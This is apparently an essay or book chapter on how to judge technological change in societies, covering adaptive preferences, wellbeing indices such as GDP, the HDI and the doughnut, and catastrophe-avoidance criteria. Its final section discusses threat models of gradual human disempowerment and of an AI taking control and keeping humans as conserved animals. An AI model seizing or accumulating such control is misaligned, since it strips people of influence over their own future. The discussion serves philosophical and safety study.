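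The analogy between persons and societies also weakens because a society can try a change in part. Some Dutch women took the pill while their neighbours watched, but a person can't try parenthood by partly having a child. A person who changes also remembers their earlier life, whereas a society's values can change without any of its members changing their minds. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values mainly before adulthood, so most change happens as the old die and the young replace them. Other studies have found that adults' values shift too, for instance after migration. To the extent Inglehart is right, later approval of a change doesn't mean that people tried both ways of living and preferred the new one.

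### The values held before, and the values held after

There are four obvious standards for judging a technology that changes people's values: the values they held before the change, the values they hold after it, approval under both, and the values they would hold after informed reflection.

Society B is a failure by the values most readers hold now. But judging the present by the values of the past would also mean rejecting much that those readers approve of. Many Europeans of 1700 would have been appalled to learn that women vote and that atheists teach children.

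It can also be hard to say what the earlier values were. Van de Poel describes work by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri on norms that people follow because each wrongly thinks the others support them. In Sudan and Burkina Faso, for example, surveys find that female genital cutting is widespread but that few people support it. A reformer who ended the practice would go against the public norm but do what most people privately wanted.

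One clear advantage of the later values is that the people who hold them have lived with the technology. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) follows the philosopher John Dewey in treating values as tools that people carry over from past experience and revise when they work badly in a new situation. On that view, the later judges have learned something. But Dewey also held that wanting a thing does not settle whether it is worth wanting. If its own people were the judges, Society B would pass easily, but so would any society that conditioned its members thoroughly enough.

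Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the classic discussion of this problem. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit what the fox can get. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if the lack of options has already shaped those wants.

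In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a poor part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water but didn't complain because they knew no other way of living. After a government programme told them what they could expect, they began to demand water and electricity from local officials. A life-satisfaction survey might have shown that they were less satisfied than before, which would have made the programme look like a failure.

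The women's wants changed once they saw that more was possible, which suggests a way to detect adaptive preferences. If Society B raised its people to be content, they could spend a few years in Society C, and some might not want to go home. This test fails if B engineered its people to be content. They might see every alternative and still prefer B, because they have no earlier or suppressed wish that the experience could bring out. Their preferences may not strictly be adaptive, since they never had to reduce their wants to fit their circumstances.

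Nussbaum's solution is a list of capabilities, such as good health and taking part in political choices, that everyone should have regardless of what they say they want. B fails when judged by that list. But anyone who uses the list has to defend it to people who sincerely don't want some of the things on it.

Another argument doesn't depend on a list. If B's rulers would have made their subjects content however bad the society was, then the subjects' contentment is no evidence that it is good. Dutch women's approval of the pill is much better evidence, since nobody designed them to approve of it and they could stop taking it. Villagers of 1700 who endorsed the sexual rules of their day faced punishment for breaking them, so by the same argument their endorsement is weak evidence too.

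This argument depends on approval being evidence of something beyond itself, so desire theorists can use it only if they add the same condition they need to answer the *Brave New World* objection.

### Approval from both sides

Requiring both sides to approve rules out Society B, and it works well for some real changes. Parents in 1700 buried many of their children, and they would have been as glad as parents today that such deaths have become rare.

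Many important changes also change the values used to judge them. If a change succeeds only when it fits the dominant values of its time, the arrival of the contraceptive pill was not a success, because the dominant values of 1963 were against it. But if a government abolished the pill tomorrow and restored the old morality, that wouldn't be a success either, because today's values are against it. Under this standard, replacing either arrangement with the other is a failure.

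The size of the steps also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that love can transform people through a series of small steps, none transformative by itself. Rulers could reach Society B the same way. Each generation might give up a little more control and approve of the step it took, even though the first would have hated where the last ended up. Whether B passes would then depend on which earlier generation we asked.

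### What people would think after informed reflection

The fourth standard corrects mistakes on both sides. A man of 1700 who opposed votes for women because he believed women couldn't reason would have to give up that objection once he knew more. People might keep other objections however much they learned. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on many religious and conservative views, the world today is in a moral catastrophe because of, for example, lost faith or sex outside marriage. People who hold these views know the present as well as anyone. Informed reflection may therefore lead different people to different verdicts.

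Somebody also has to decide which conditions are good for reflection, and van de Poel points out that this decision is itself a value judgement. The same person might reach different conclusions after a year in a monastery than after a year in Amsterdam.

Society B is an even harder case, because its engineered people might learn all the facts and still approve. Some philosophers look instead to *second-order desires*, desires about what to desire, like a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. But rulers who can design people's desires can design these too. An outsider could give B's people the ability to imagine and want another life only by redesigning them, and their new judgment might then depend as much on the outsider as the old one did on the rulers.

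### Attachment to the familiar

People who reject Society B may be making the same mistake as people in 1700 who would have rejected the present. Swierstra thinks Western societies have grown used to new technology while most of their members remain "moral conservatives", probably because people identify more closely with their values than with their tools. He admits he has no evidence for this, but it is easy to believe.

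In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for such a bias, which they called the *reversal test*. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something, they should explain why the present amount is about right. A Dutch conservative of 1963 who wanted sexual rules neither looser nor stricter would have needed such an explanation. He might have had a good one, for instance that people had built their marriages around the existing rules.

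The main objection to Society B, that its rulers are too hard to remove, does fairly well on this test. Many people who dislike B's permanent authority would also like their own governments to be easier to remove than they are now, so they aren't just defending the amount of permanence they are used to. The objection that B's people are too happy does worse. Someone who holds it, but wouldn't want people today to be less happy, has to explain why today's level of happiness is the right one.

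### Which standards survive

Judging a technology only by the values people held before it would rule out changes that corrected real mistakes. Judging it only by the values they hold afterward would let anyone with enough control over people's minds meet the standard. Approval under both sets of values is good evidence of success, provided that people were free to disapprove both before and after the change. But if both were required, ending an established injustice couldn't count as success when the earlier values supported it.

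Informed reflection can still serve as a standard, but only if nobody with a stake in the answer has shaped the people reflecting in order to get it. Those people must also be able to try other ways of living and go back. Under the first condition, the approval of B's people can't show that B is good, though B might be excellent. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require deciding whether contentment is enough for a good life.

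This standard isn't neutral. It favours people who think values should be open to question, and someone who believes that doubting God's law is a sin has good reason to reject it from the start. It could also lead a society to turn down a wonderful future because the only people who could confirm how good it was would have been designed to say so. Nobody has yet done reflection on the scale the standard requires, which is one reason some philosophers want a "long reflection", a safe period for working out humanity's values before it makes irreversible choices. Until then, anyone who uses the standard has to guess what people would conclude, and will probably guess something close to their own existing views.

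## Measuring how well a changing society is doing

Statistics are an attractive way to judge a technological change because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree on how many children died last year. But someone has to choose what to count, whom to count and when to stop, and those choices can determine whether the change seems good or bad. British industrialisation is a useful example of this because historians still argue about whether it was good for the people who lived through it, long after it ended.

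### British industrialisation

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English manufacturers growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) thinks Engels was largely right about that period. Allen compares output per worker with the real wage, which is what a wage could buy. The bottom row of the table combines the two periods above it.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
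|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| 1780–1900 | +177% | +150% |

Allen's *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income* finds that between 1800 and 1840 output per worker rose 37%, real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. A girl who started work in a mill at ten in 1800 would have been fifty by the end of that period. An economist writing in 1840 could fairly have concluded that sixty years of new machinery had done little for the people who worked it. By 1900, when most of the people who had waited for the gains were dead, wages had grown two and a half times and had nearly caught up with output.

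Whether her generation's losses count against industrialisation depends partly on why wages stalled. Some historians blame war, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, Britain could have had the machines without the stall. Allen thinks the stall was part of the growth process. New technology raised demand for capital, which raised profits, and owners saved some of those profits to buy the equipment that eventually raised wages. On this account, the early workers' stalled wages in effect funded their grandchildren's gains. His model tracks the history closely, but this doesn't show that private profit was the only way to pay for the equipment.

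Historians also dispute the figures. Gregory Clark calculates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than most historians believe, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Even if everyone accepted Allen's figures, they would still need something to compare them with. Britain's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and Malthus had expected population growth to force wages back down to subsistence, so by that standard flat wages were an achievement.

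Wages also don't measure what people endured to earn them, so historians study height too. Children who eat badly or are often ill tend to become shorter adults. In 1990, Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found from military records that British men born around 1850 were shorter than men born a generation earlier, although wages were rising by then. Other historians date the decline earlier. Some of the decline may not be real, because the army relied on volunteers, and taller, healthier men may have chosen not to enlist once civilian jobs paid better.

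Life expectancy in England stayed close to 40 from the 1820s until about 1870. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that in the largest provincial towns it fell from about 35 in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. Wages in those towns were higher than in the countryside, so a farm labourer who moved to Manchester might earn more and lose more of his children. His decision to move is some evidence that he thought it worthwhile, but his children had no say in it.

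None of these series covers the enslaved people in the American South who grew much of the cotton for British mills. Anyone who includes them can call the early decades a success only if they think that gains elsewhere can make up for slavery and that those gains were very large.

### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Governments need a figure like this to plan budgets and spot recessions. As a measure of how well people are doing, GDP weights everything by its price. A thousand pounds' worth of insulin counts the same as a thousand-pound watch, so people with more money to spend have more influence on the total.

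A father who looks after his own children adds nothing to GDP, but if two fathers pay each other for childcare, GDP rises. New technology widens the gap between GDP and how well off people are, because it often makes valuable things cheap. If a £10 pill replaces a £10,000 operation, the immediate effect is to lower GDP by £9,990, although the patients are better off. Free online services barely appear in GDP.

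*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, notes that the world economy shrank in only two years between 1980 and 2025, while people grew more anxious about their jobs, their health and the reliability of public institutions. In Northern America, healthy life expectancy stopped improving in the early 2010s and was falling even before the Covid pandemic, although GDP per person kept growing. The group compares artificial intelligence to the Industrial Revolution. AI could bring much faster productivity growth together with mass unemployment and new weapons, and GDP alone would capture only part of these effects.

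### The Human Development Index

The United Nations has published the Human Development Index since 1990. Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who devised it, wanted a single number simple enough to compete with GDP. It combines three scores, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Health** = (life expectancy − 20) / 65
- **Education** = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (adults' average years of schooling / 15)
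- **Income** = (ln *y* − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100), where *y* is national income per person in dollars, adjusted for local prices

The index is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product:

HDI = (health × education × income)<sup>1/3</sup>

Because the income score uses a logarithm (ln), going from $1,000 to $2,000 raises it as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000. This reflects the plausible view that an extra dollar matters more to the poor. The index leaves out political freedom, inequality and the natural environment.

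Giving the three scores equal weight implicitly sets a money value on a year of life. In a country where life expectancy is 60 and income is $1,000 per person, one more year of life raises the index as much as an extra $59 of annual income. Where life expectancy is 80 and income is $50,000, an extra year is worth about $5,500. The economist Martin Ravallion has criticised the index for implying trade-offs of this kind. The gap is smaller as a share of income, but the extra year still counts for more in the richer country, at about 11% of income compared with 6% in the poorer one. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weights easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary".

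### Whether one good can make up for another

Until 2010 the Human Development Index used the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, but it now uses the geometric mean. This choice can change which society ranks higher. If one society scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for wealth and 0.3 for political freedom, and another scores 0.68 for all three, the first has the higher arithmetic mean (0.70 against 0.68), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.68 against 0.62).

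| | Health | Wealth | Freedom | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven society | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Even society | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the uneven society higher, and the geometric mean ranks the even one higher. With an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in health always cancels a loss of 0.1 in freedom, however little freedom is left. A geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so halving freedom from 0.3 to 0.15 would cancel out only if another score doubled, and neither of the uneven society's 0.9 scores can double on a scale that stops at 1. A society with no freedom would score zero overall, however healthy and rich it was.

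Choosing between the two means is therefore a judgement about how far one good can make up for a shortage of another, and more data about either society wouldn't settle it. Someone who thinks good healthcare can compensate people for having no vote should prefer the arithmetic mean, while someone who thinks a good life needs some of everything should prefer the geometric mean or something stricter. The strictest rule would compare only the societies' worst scores, which are 0.3 and 0.68. Some philosophers think the value of a future is also like a product, so one very low factor is enough to make the total value low.

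The choice of mean affects the ranking only if the uneven society's freedom score is between 0.24 and 0.39. The uneven society ranks lower under both means if its score is below that range, and higher under both if its score is above it.

Weights can also change the result. In the example, each score has a weight of one third. Few people could say whether freedom deserves 33% or 37%, but if it had 37% and the other two scores shared the rest, the arithmetic mean would also put the even society ahead.

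Statisticians have tried to find weights without choosing them personally. One method derives them from the data, for instance by giving more weight to indicators that tend to rise and fall together. But indicators can move together without being important, and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP observes that this method only hides the value judgement. Researchers can also ask experts or the public, but the answers depend on how they word the question and whom they ask. A third method estimates how strongly each good is associated with life satisfaction and uses the results as weights. This makes life satisfaction the underlying standard, which an objective list theorist would reject.

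### Asking people how satisfied they are

A typical life satisfaction survey asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. This lets them decide how much each part of their lives matters, but it also means accepting their answers even when they have lowered their hopes to fit what they can get.

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any one time, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer after the Second World War. He suggested that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's, so a rise for everyone leaves nobody feeling better off. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, using data from many more countries, found that people in richer countries were more satisfied and that satisfaction often rose as countries grew richer. They argued that the flat trend in satisfaction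 in Japan came partly from changes in the survey questions. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that income and happiness rise and fall together over booms and recessions, but that the link disappears over longer periods.

The dispute is hard to settle because the effect could be real but very slow. Suppose each doubling of income adds half a point to average satisfaction. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, so satisfaction would rise by about one seventieth of a point a year. A small change in the wording of the survey question could hide a rise that small.

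People may also change what they mean by a given number. A woman who rated her life 7 in 1960 and 7 again in 2000 might have gained nothing, or gained a great deal and come to expect more. The difference matters a lot to a hedonist. Someone who thinks it is good in itself that fewer children die can count fewer deaths as progress even if nobody's rating changes.

### The Global Flourishing Study

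Some researchers think a single question about satisfaction is too narrow. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 adults in 22 countries, counting Hong Kong, with samples meant to represent each country's population. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years. Their index averages twelve answers, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

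Indonesia had the highest average, 8.10 out of 10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. Leaving out the two financial questions moves Brazil from 15th to 9th and Sweden from 13th to 18th. VanderWeele and colleagues publish both versions because scholars disagree about whether money is part of a good life or only a means to one. They also warn against treating either version as a ranking, since people in different cultures may understand the questions and the scale differently.

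In one study, people in countries with a higher GDP per person tended to report less meaning in their lives. The researchers don't claim that growth causes this, and they suggest that a decline in religion may explain much of it. Comparing countries at one moment can't show what happens to a single country as it gets richer, so following the same countries for decades would be a better test of whether prosperity takes away people's sense of purpose.

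The questions also reflect views about how people should live. One is whether the respondent always acts to promote good in all circumstances, so a conceited person might score higher than a good but modest one. Another counts the ability to give up happiness now for greater happiness later as part of flourishing, so someone who lives for the present scores lower.

A good result can have a bad cause. Adults who reported abuse in childhood were more likely to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers, but nobody would call a society successful for producing volunteers through child abuse.

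The most important finding for a changing society may be about the young. Averaged across the 22 countries, flourishing is flat between the ages of 18 and 49 and higher after that, whereas earlier research on life satisfaction had found young adults doing better than the middle-aged. The first year of data can't show whether today's young adults will recover as they get older or belong to a generation that will stay worse off.

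### A social minimum and an ecological ceiling

The economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut" has an inner ring of minimum standards for people and an outer ring of limits on the damage people do to the planet. Humanity is meant to live between the two. The doughnut doesn't average everything into one score.

In *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, Fanning and Raworth (2025) track 35 indicators, most of them from 2000 to 2022. Over that period, global GDP more than doubled, and the median share of people below the social minimum fell from 47% to 35%. The median overshoot of the ecological limits rose from 75% to 96%, so the typical ecological indicator ended up at almost twice its limit.

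Because the two rings are separate, better schools can't cancel out a damaged climate. Within each ring, though, a median gives every indicator equal weight and can hide large changes in opposite directions. For example, the share of people without internet access fell from 93% to 37%, while the share living under autocratic governments rose from 46% to 71%.

Every minimum also needs a cut-off. One indicator is the share of people who live in countries where more than 25 in every 1,000 children die before age five. If a country of a billion people reduced its rate from 90 to 26, the indicator wouldn't change. If the rate then fell to 24, all billion people would immediately stop counting as below the minimum, even though the earlier improvement had saved far more children.

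The doughnut sets no standard for how good life should be above the minimum, so it doesn't distinguish a world where everyone has just enough from one where everyone thrives. This suits people who think reaching enough is what matters, but it leaves out much of what others hope for from technology.

Fanning and Raworth conclude that nations should stop depending on endless growth. Their figures support this better for rich countries than for poor ones. In the richest fifth of countries, 6.6% of people fall below the social minimum on the median social indicator, and the median ecological overshoot is 273%. In the poorest two-fifths, the figures are 60% and 1%. Someone mainly concerned with deprivation could reasonably want those poorer countries to grow a good deal first. Fanning and Raworth accept that priorities differ between countries, and say research on alternatives to growth matters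 most for high-income ones.

### The UN's proposals of 2026

*Counting What Counts* (May 2026) recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators to use alongside GDP. They range from conflict deaths and healthy life expectancy to loneliness, the wealth of the richest 1% and the state of ecosystems. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect data for those.

A dashboard of separate indicators avoids having to weigh loneliness against clean water. But the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard doesn't show whether the country is better off overall. The group therefore recommends developing a few headline numbers as well, but could not agree on which ones. It describes two possibilities. The simpler one would adjust average household income up or down according to how equal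 the country is. The broader one would make the same adjustment, then reduce the result for poor performance in areas such as health and the environment.

Even the simpler option requires deciding how bad inequality is. A well-known formula by Amartya Sen multiplies average income by one minus the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1. A country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.30 scores $14,000. A country with an average income of $22,000 and a Gini of 0.45 scores $12,100, so it ranks lower despite its higher average income.

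By September 2026, some governments wanted no headline number, others wanted a few, and others wanted a single index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution. If value pluralism is right, we should expect this disagreement, and better statistics won't end it.

### What indicators can and cannot show

Indicators are useful for refuting false claims of success. Allen's figures, for example, show that British workers did not share fully in the growth of the early nineteenth century. Indicators can also show which people are below a minimum and whether their situation is improving. They work less well for people nobody counts, arrangements that can't be undone and disasters that haven't happened.

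Surveys can only reach people who are alive and able to answer. The Global Flourishing Study covers only adults and includes no low-income countries. Farm animals appear in GDP as meat and eggs. The UN dashboard has an indicator for biodiversity, but it wouldn't change if a billion more hens were kept in misery. Future people can't answer questions either, so the expert group proposes tracking what they will inherit, including machinery, ecosystems and trust between strangers. This is a sensible substitute, though it assumes that later generations will value the things we choose to track.

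Society B, whose people can never change their rulers, would do very well on the new dashboard. Its citizens are rich and satisfied with their lives, and they would probably report great confidence in the civil service. None of the 31 indicators measures whether people can vote their government out, perhaps partly because many participants in the group's consultations had warned against politically sensitive indicators. The group says that its few indicators for peace and human rights give only a partial view, and that countries need other safeguards too.

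The Global Flourishing Study has a similar gap. It defines flourishing to include the community a person lives in, but leaves community out of the main index because cultures agree less about good government than about individual wellbeing. The doughnut does count people living under autocracies, so Society B would fall short there. But that indicator covers only the present form of government, so it treats an autocracy that will collapse next year the same as one that will last forever. It therefore can't measure lock-in, which depends on what changes are still possible.

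Risk is just as hard to see. If Society C halved its 1% chance of ruin each century, its wages, health and life satisfaction might all stay the same. The American economy grew by about 6% in 1962, when by Kennedy's estimate the chance of all-out nuclear war reached at least one in three. The dashboard's indicator for peace is the number of conflict deaths, which reflects a country's past wars but gives very little information about its risk of another. The expert group call resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, "notoriously difficult to measure", and want more work on it.

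## The case for aiming only to avoid catastrophe

Under the minimal criterion, a society succeeds if it avoids catastrophe. By this standard, halving Society C's risk of ruin would be the most important thing the society could do, even though it might not change any of its statistics. People would then decide for themselves what to do with their future.

The view is most attractive when applied to a trustee who looks after an orphan's inheritance. He doesn't know whether she will want to farm or to dance, and it isn't his place to decide. He has done his job if the money is still there when she grows up, but not if he has lost it on a dance school he felt sure she would love, however good his taste. People living through a technological upheaval also hold something in trust for their descendants, whose wishes they know even less about.

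### Five versions of the criterion

The least demanding version of this aim is to avoid only extinction. Extinction must be defined carefully, because the universe will eventually become unable to support life, and humanity will then die out whatever anyone does. It also would not be a disaster if our descendants evolved into a new species. Greaves suggests that the best definition of this kind is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

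Bostrom's "existential catastrophe" includes extinction, but also permanent stagnation, a flawed form of technological maturity, and the later ruin of a good one. Stagnation might mean a collapse without recovery, a plateau, or repeated collapses. In a flawed maturity, unconscious machines might replace people, leaving enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. A good maturity might be ruined later if rival factions used up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

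Both versions concern the whole human future, so a society can pass them despite horrors from which humanity recovers. To emphasize how much worse extinction would be, Bostrom notes that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust hardly show up on a graph of world population. But many people will find a criterion too easy if the twentieth century passes it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes researchers on existential risk for paying strikingly little attention to work on genocide and its prevention.

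The political theorist Judith Shklar, who fled Latvia as a child, argued in "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) that politics should begin from the worst thing people do to each other, which she took to be cruelty, and from the fear it causes. She defined cruelty as the strong deliberately inflicting pain, mainly physical, on the weak to get something they want. Because governments control the police and the army, she wanted limits on their power. Her standard is stricter than Bostrom's about how a state treats its prisoners, but a gentle society that never leaves Earth would meet it.

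Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people in pain have a claim on others' help, but people who are already doing well have no similar claim to be made happier. He proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with the least amount of avoidable suffering for all. New technology makes this goal more demanding because it changes what is avoidable. A rich country's government could do little about polio in 1940, but by 1970 there were vaccines, and a government that let children catch it had failed them.

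In 1958 R. N. Smart argued that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would have a duty to use a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, because people who go on living will suffer at some point. Popper cared about other things too, including tolerance and resistance to tyranny, so the example refutes a simpler view than his. But the objection to the weapon has to rest on something besides the badness of suffering. Once a criterion rules out both extinction and suffering, somebody has to decide how much of one to risk to reduce the other.

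In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, Hans Jonas told people to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He wrote "genuine" to rule out both the extinction of human beings and their degradation, since he worried about technologies that remake people as well as those that kill them. He also thought people often learn what they value only when they see it threatened, so he argued that a gloomy forecast should count for more than a hopeful one when humanity's existence or nature is at stake.

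### Whether people agree more about evils

Jonas and Shklar both thought that evils are easier to recognise than goods. That suggests an argument for the minimal criterion in any of its versions:

1. People with very different ideas of a good life should be able to accept the criterion.
2. They agree more about what is bad than about what is good.
3. So the criterion should consist of things to avoid.

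Not everyone thinks human extinction would be bad, even though we might expect more agreement about it than about any other evil. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked small online samples in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humanity died out within about a century. Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. Some philosophers wouldn't call it bad either. Greaves mentions those who care most about reducing suffering and those who think humans harm other species so much that the world would be better without them.

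Agreement weakens further when people have to rank evils. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. When a different sample ranked eight priorities, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

Respondents ranked extinction low even though the chance they gave it was not negligible. The median American put it at 5% this century and said it would have to reach 30% to deserve first place. Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that threshold by first asking people about a threat to a single city of a million people. The median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, but people's priorities barely changed.

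Most of the goals people ranked above preventing extinction are also to prevent some evil, such as illness or poverty. The results therefore support Popper's version more than one about extinction.

### Whether only catastrophes are irreversible

British towns cleaned up their water after cholera had killed tens of thousands of people. Bostrom points out that learning this way, by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and preventing a repeat, does not work against an existential catastrophe. The argument from irreversibility has two premises: a society should guard most carefully against failures that nobody can correct, and catastrophes are those failures.

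The second premise is wrong, because a failure can be permanent without being a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists some decisions that might become permanent in the coming decades, such as which legal rights digital minds have and who gets the resources of space. Suppose the first country to reach other solar systems keeps them forever, and its descendants live very well there while everyone else's descendants have only Earth. Humanity has survived and much of its future is good, but the unfairness can never be undone.

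A temporary disaster can also be as bad as extinction. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world goes back to normal. Greaves thinks there may be practical reasons to exclude this case from the definition of existential catastrophe, since no real threat resembles it. But milder versions are common. Britain eventually fixed much of what was wrong with its mills, but this didn't undo the harm to a girl who had started work in one in 1800 and spent forty years there.

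Irreversibility is a good reason to be careful with every permanent decision, including those that would leave humanity alive and fairly well off. It doesn't show that failures people can correct later are unimportant.

### How much our ignorance supports

Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they would run a serious risk of choosing a future that only looked best at the time. Since people may not yet know what a great outcome would be, he thinks they should preserve and improve their ability to find out.

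Someone could argue from this to the minimal criterion by adding that people do know some outcomes to avoid, and that they shouldn't aim at anything they can't identify. But people who don't know their final goal can still identify things that would help them find it. Bostrom's own list includes much better judgement, a greater ability to coordinate, more powerful technology, and uncorrupted values. A trustee who guards the orphan's money but never sends her to school keeps her options open in one sense, but leaves her badly prepared to choose among them when she comes of age.

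People are also ignorant about catastrophes. Jonas's rule works well when only one option comes with a gloomy forecast. But research on dangerous viruses could start a pandemic by accident or supply the vaccine that stops one, so a government following the rule has reason both to ban the research and to fund it. A stricter rule, always to choose the option with the best worst case, is no better. Bostrom notes that every option carries some risk of extinction, so people following that rule should plan as if extinction were coming and enjoy themselves while they can. He also warns that governments could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or oppressive security services, which might increase the overall risk.

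### Whether rivals can agree not to die

In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though they still disagreed about how people should live. The argument from coordination generalises from cases like this. Its premises are that a transformation can go well only if rival powers cooperate, and that rivals who share almost no other goal still want to survive. Its conclusion is that survival should be the goal.

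Even if everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, they may not pay to prevent it. Bostrom describes safety from existential catastrophe as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and brings a benefit of 50, divided equally among ten countries. Together they would gain 40, but a country that paid for it alone would get back only 5 of the 10 it spent. The real problem is worse because most of the benefit goes to future people, who can't pay. With some technologies, a single country that broke a safety agreement could undo the efforts of all the others.

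Rivals may also accept some risk of dying to avoid losing. In a 1958 debate with Bertrand Russell, the philosopher Sidney Hook argued that free countries should risk nuclear war rather than submit to Soviet rule. Both men thought war and tyranny were terrible, but they still disagreed on policy.

These problems would be at least as severe for rivals trying to agree on a shared religion or a world constitution, so the argument is a good guide to what governments should negotiate about first. But a goal that rivals can agree on may still fall short of success. Two parents in a bitter divorce may be able to agree only that neither will hit the children, and keeping that agreement isn't enough to give the children a good childhood.

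### Too narrow or too wide

People who think Society B has gone badly wrong need a version of the criterion that B fails.

| What the criterion rules out | Society A (safe, free and poor) | Society B (rich and contented under permanent rulers) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Passes | Passes |
| Existential catastrophe | Fails if it can never develop further | Depends on what a good future needs |
| Cruelty and fear | Passes | Passes if its rulers stay gentle |
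| Avoidable suffering | Fails if it could cure more people | Passes |
| Loss of genuine human life | Passes | Depends on what "genuine" means |

Shklar would have distrusted B because she expected people with unchecked power to abuse it. That is an excellent reason to distrust any real government. But if B's rulers stayed gentle forever, her prediction would be false and she would need another objection.

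That leaves the versions based on existential catastrophe and on genuine human life, and nobody can apply either to B without deciding what is good. Bostrom accepts this about flawed realization and later ruin. Greaves considers what humanity's "potential" could mean and finds that a neutral observer could not measure it. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves it unchanged. If potential is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible from now on, the dictatorship again does little damage to it, because people acting that well would not keep the dictatorship. Greaves concludes that a loss of potential has to mean a loss of *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. To calculate that, someone has to assign a value to every possible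 future, including the good ones.

This is a serious problem for the minimal criterion because the arguments for it support only its narrow versions. People may agree that extinction is bad, but they don't agree about the value of every possible future. If they know too little to aim at a good future, they also know too little to say how much of one they have lost. Similarly, a trustee who had to estimate how happy the orphan would be in each possible career would give up the modesty that made his position attractive.

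A defender could try an intermediate version. Bostrom thinks some value judgements are uncontroversial. Almost everyone, for example, would condemn a future in which a few people scrape a miserable living in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology lies unused. The criterion could therefore rule out extinction along with any permanent state that nearly every moral view condemns. That would probably cover most of the futures people fear, but not B, because a hedonist would welcome it.

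### Losing control a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. If AI systems came to meet these needs better and more cheaply, governments and companies would no longer depend on people. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, as many rulers with oil money have shown. Citizens could try to resist, but they would depend on institutions over which they had less and less influence. This could happen simply because employers and ministers kept choosing the better tool, without any machine rebelling or deceiving anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which they regard as an existential catastrophe.

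Whether they are right depends on what happens next and on what matters. People might lose their livelihoods and die, which would be a failure even under the narrowest version of the aim, but recognizing it then would be too late to help. Or people might live comfortably under an AI that has taken control. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that keeps humans alive much as humans have conserved giant pandas, and calls this an existential catastrophe because the future it creates has almost no value. That future might have more value if the AI systems were happy, or filled the world with beings who were. Greaves says that another kind of being could replace humans without catastrophe if it had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Jonas would presumably answer that people who no longer decide anything important aren't living genuine human lives.

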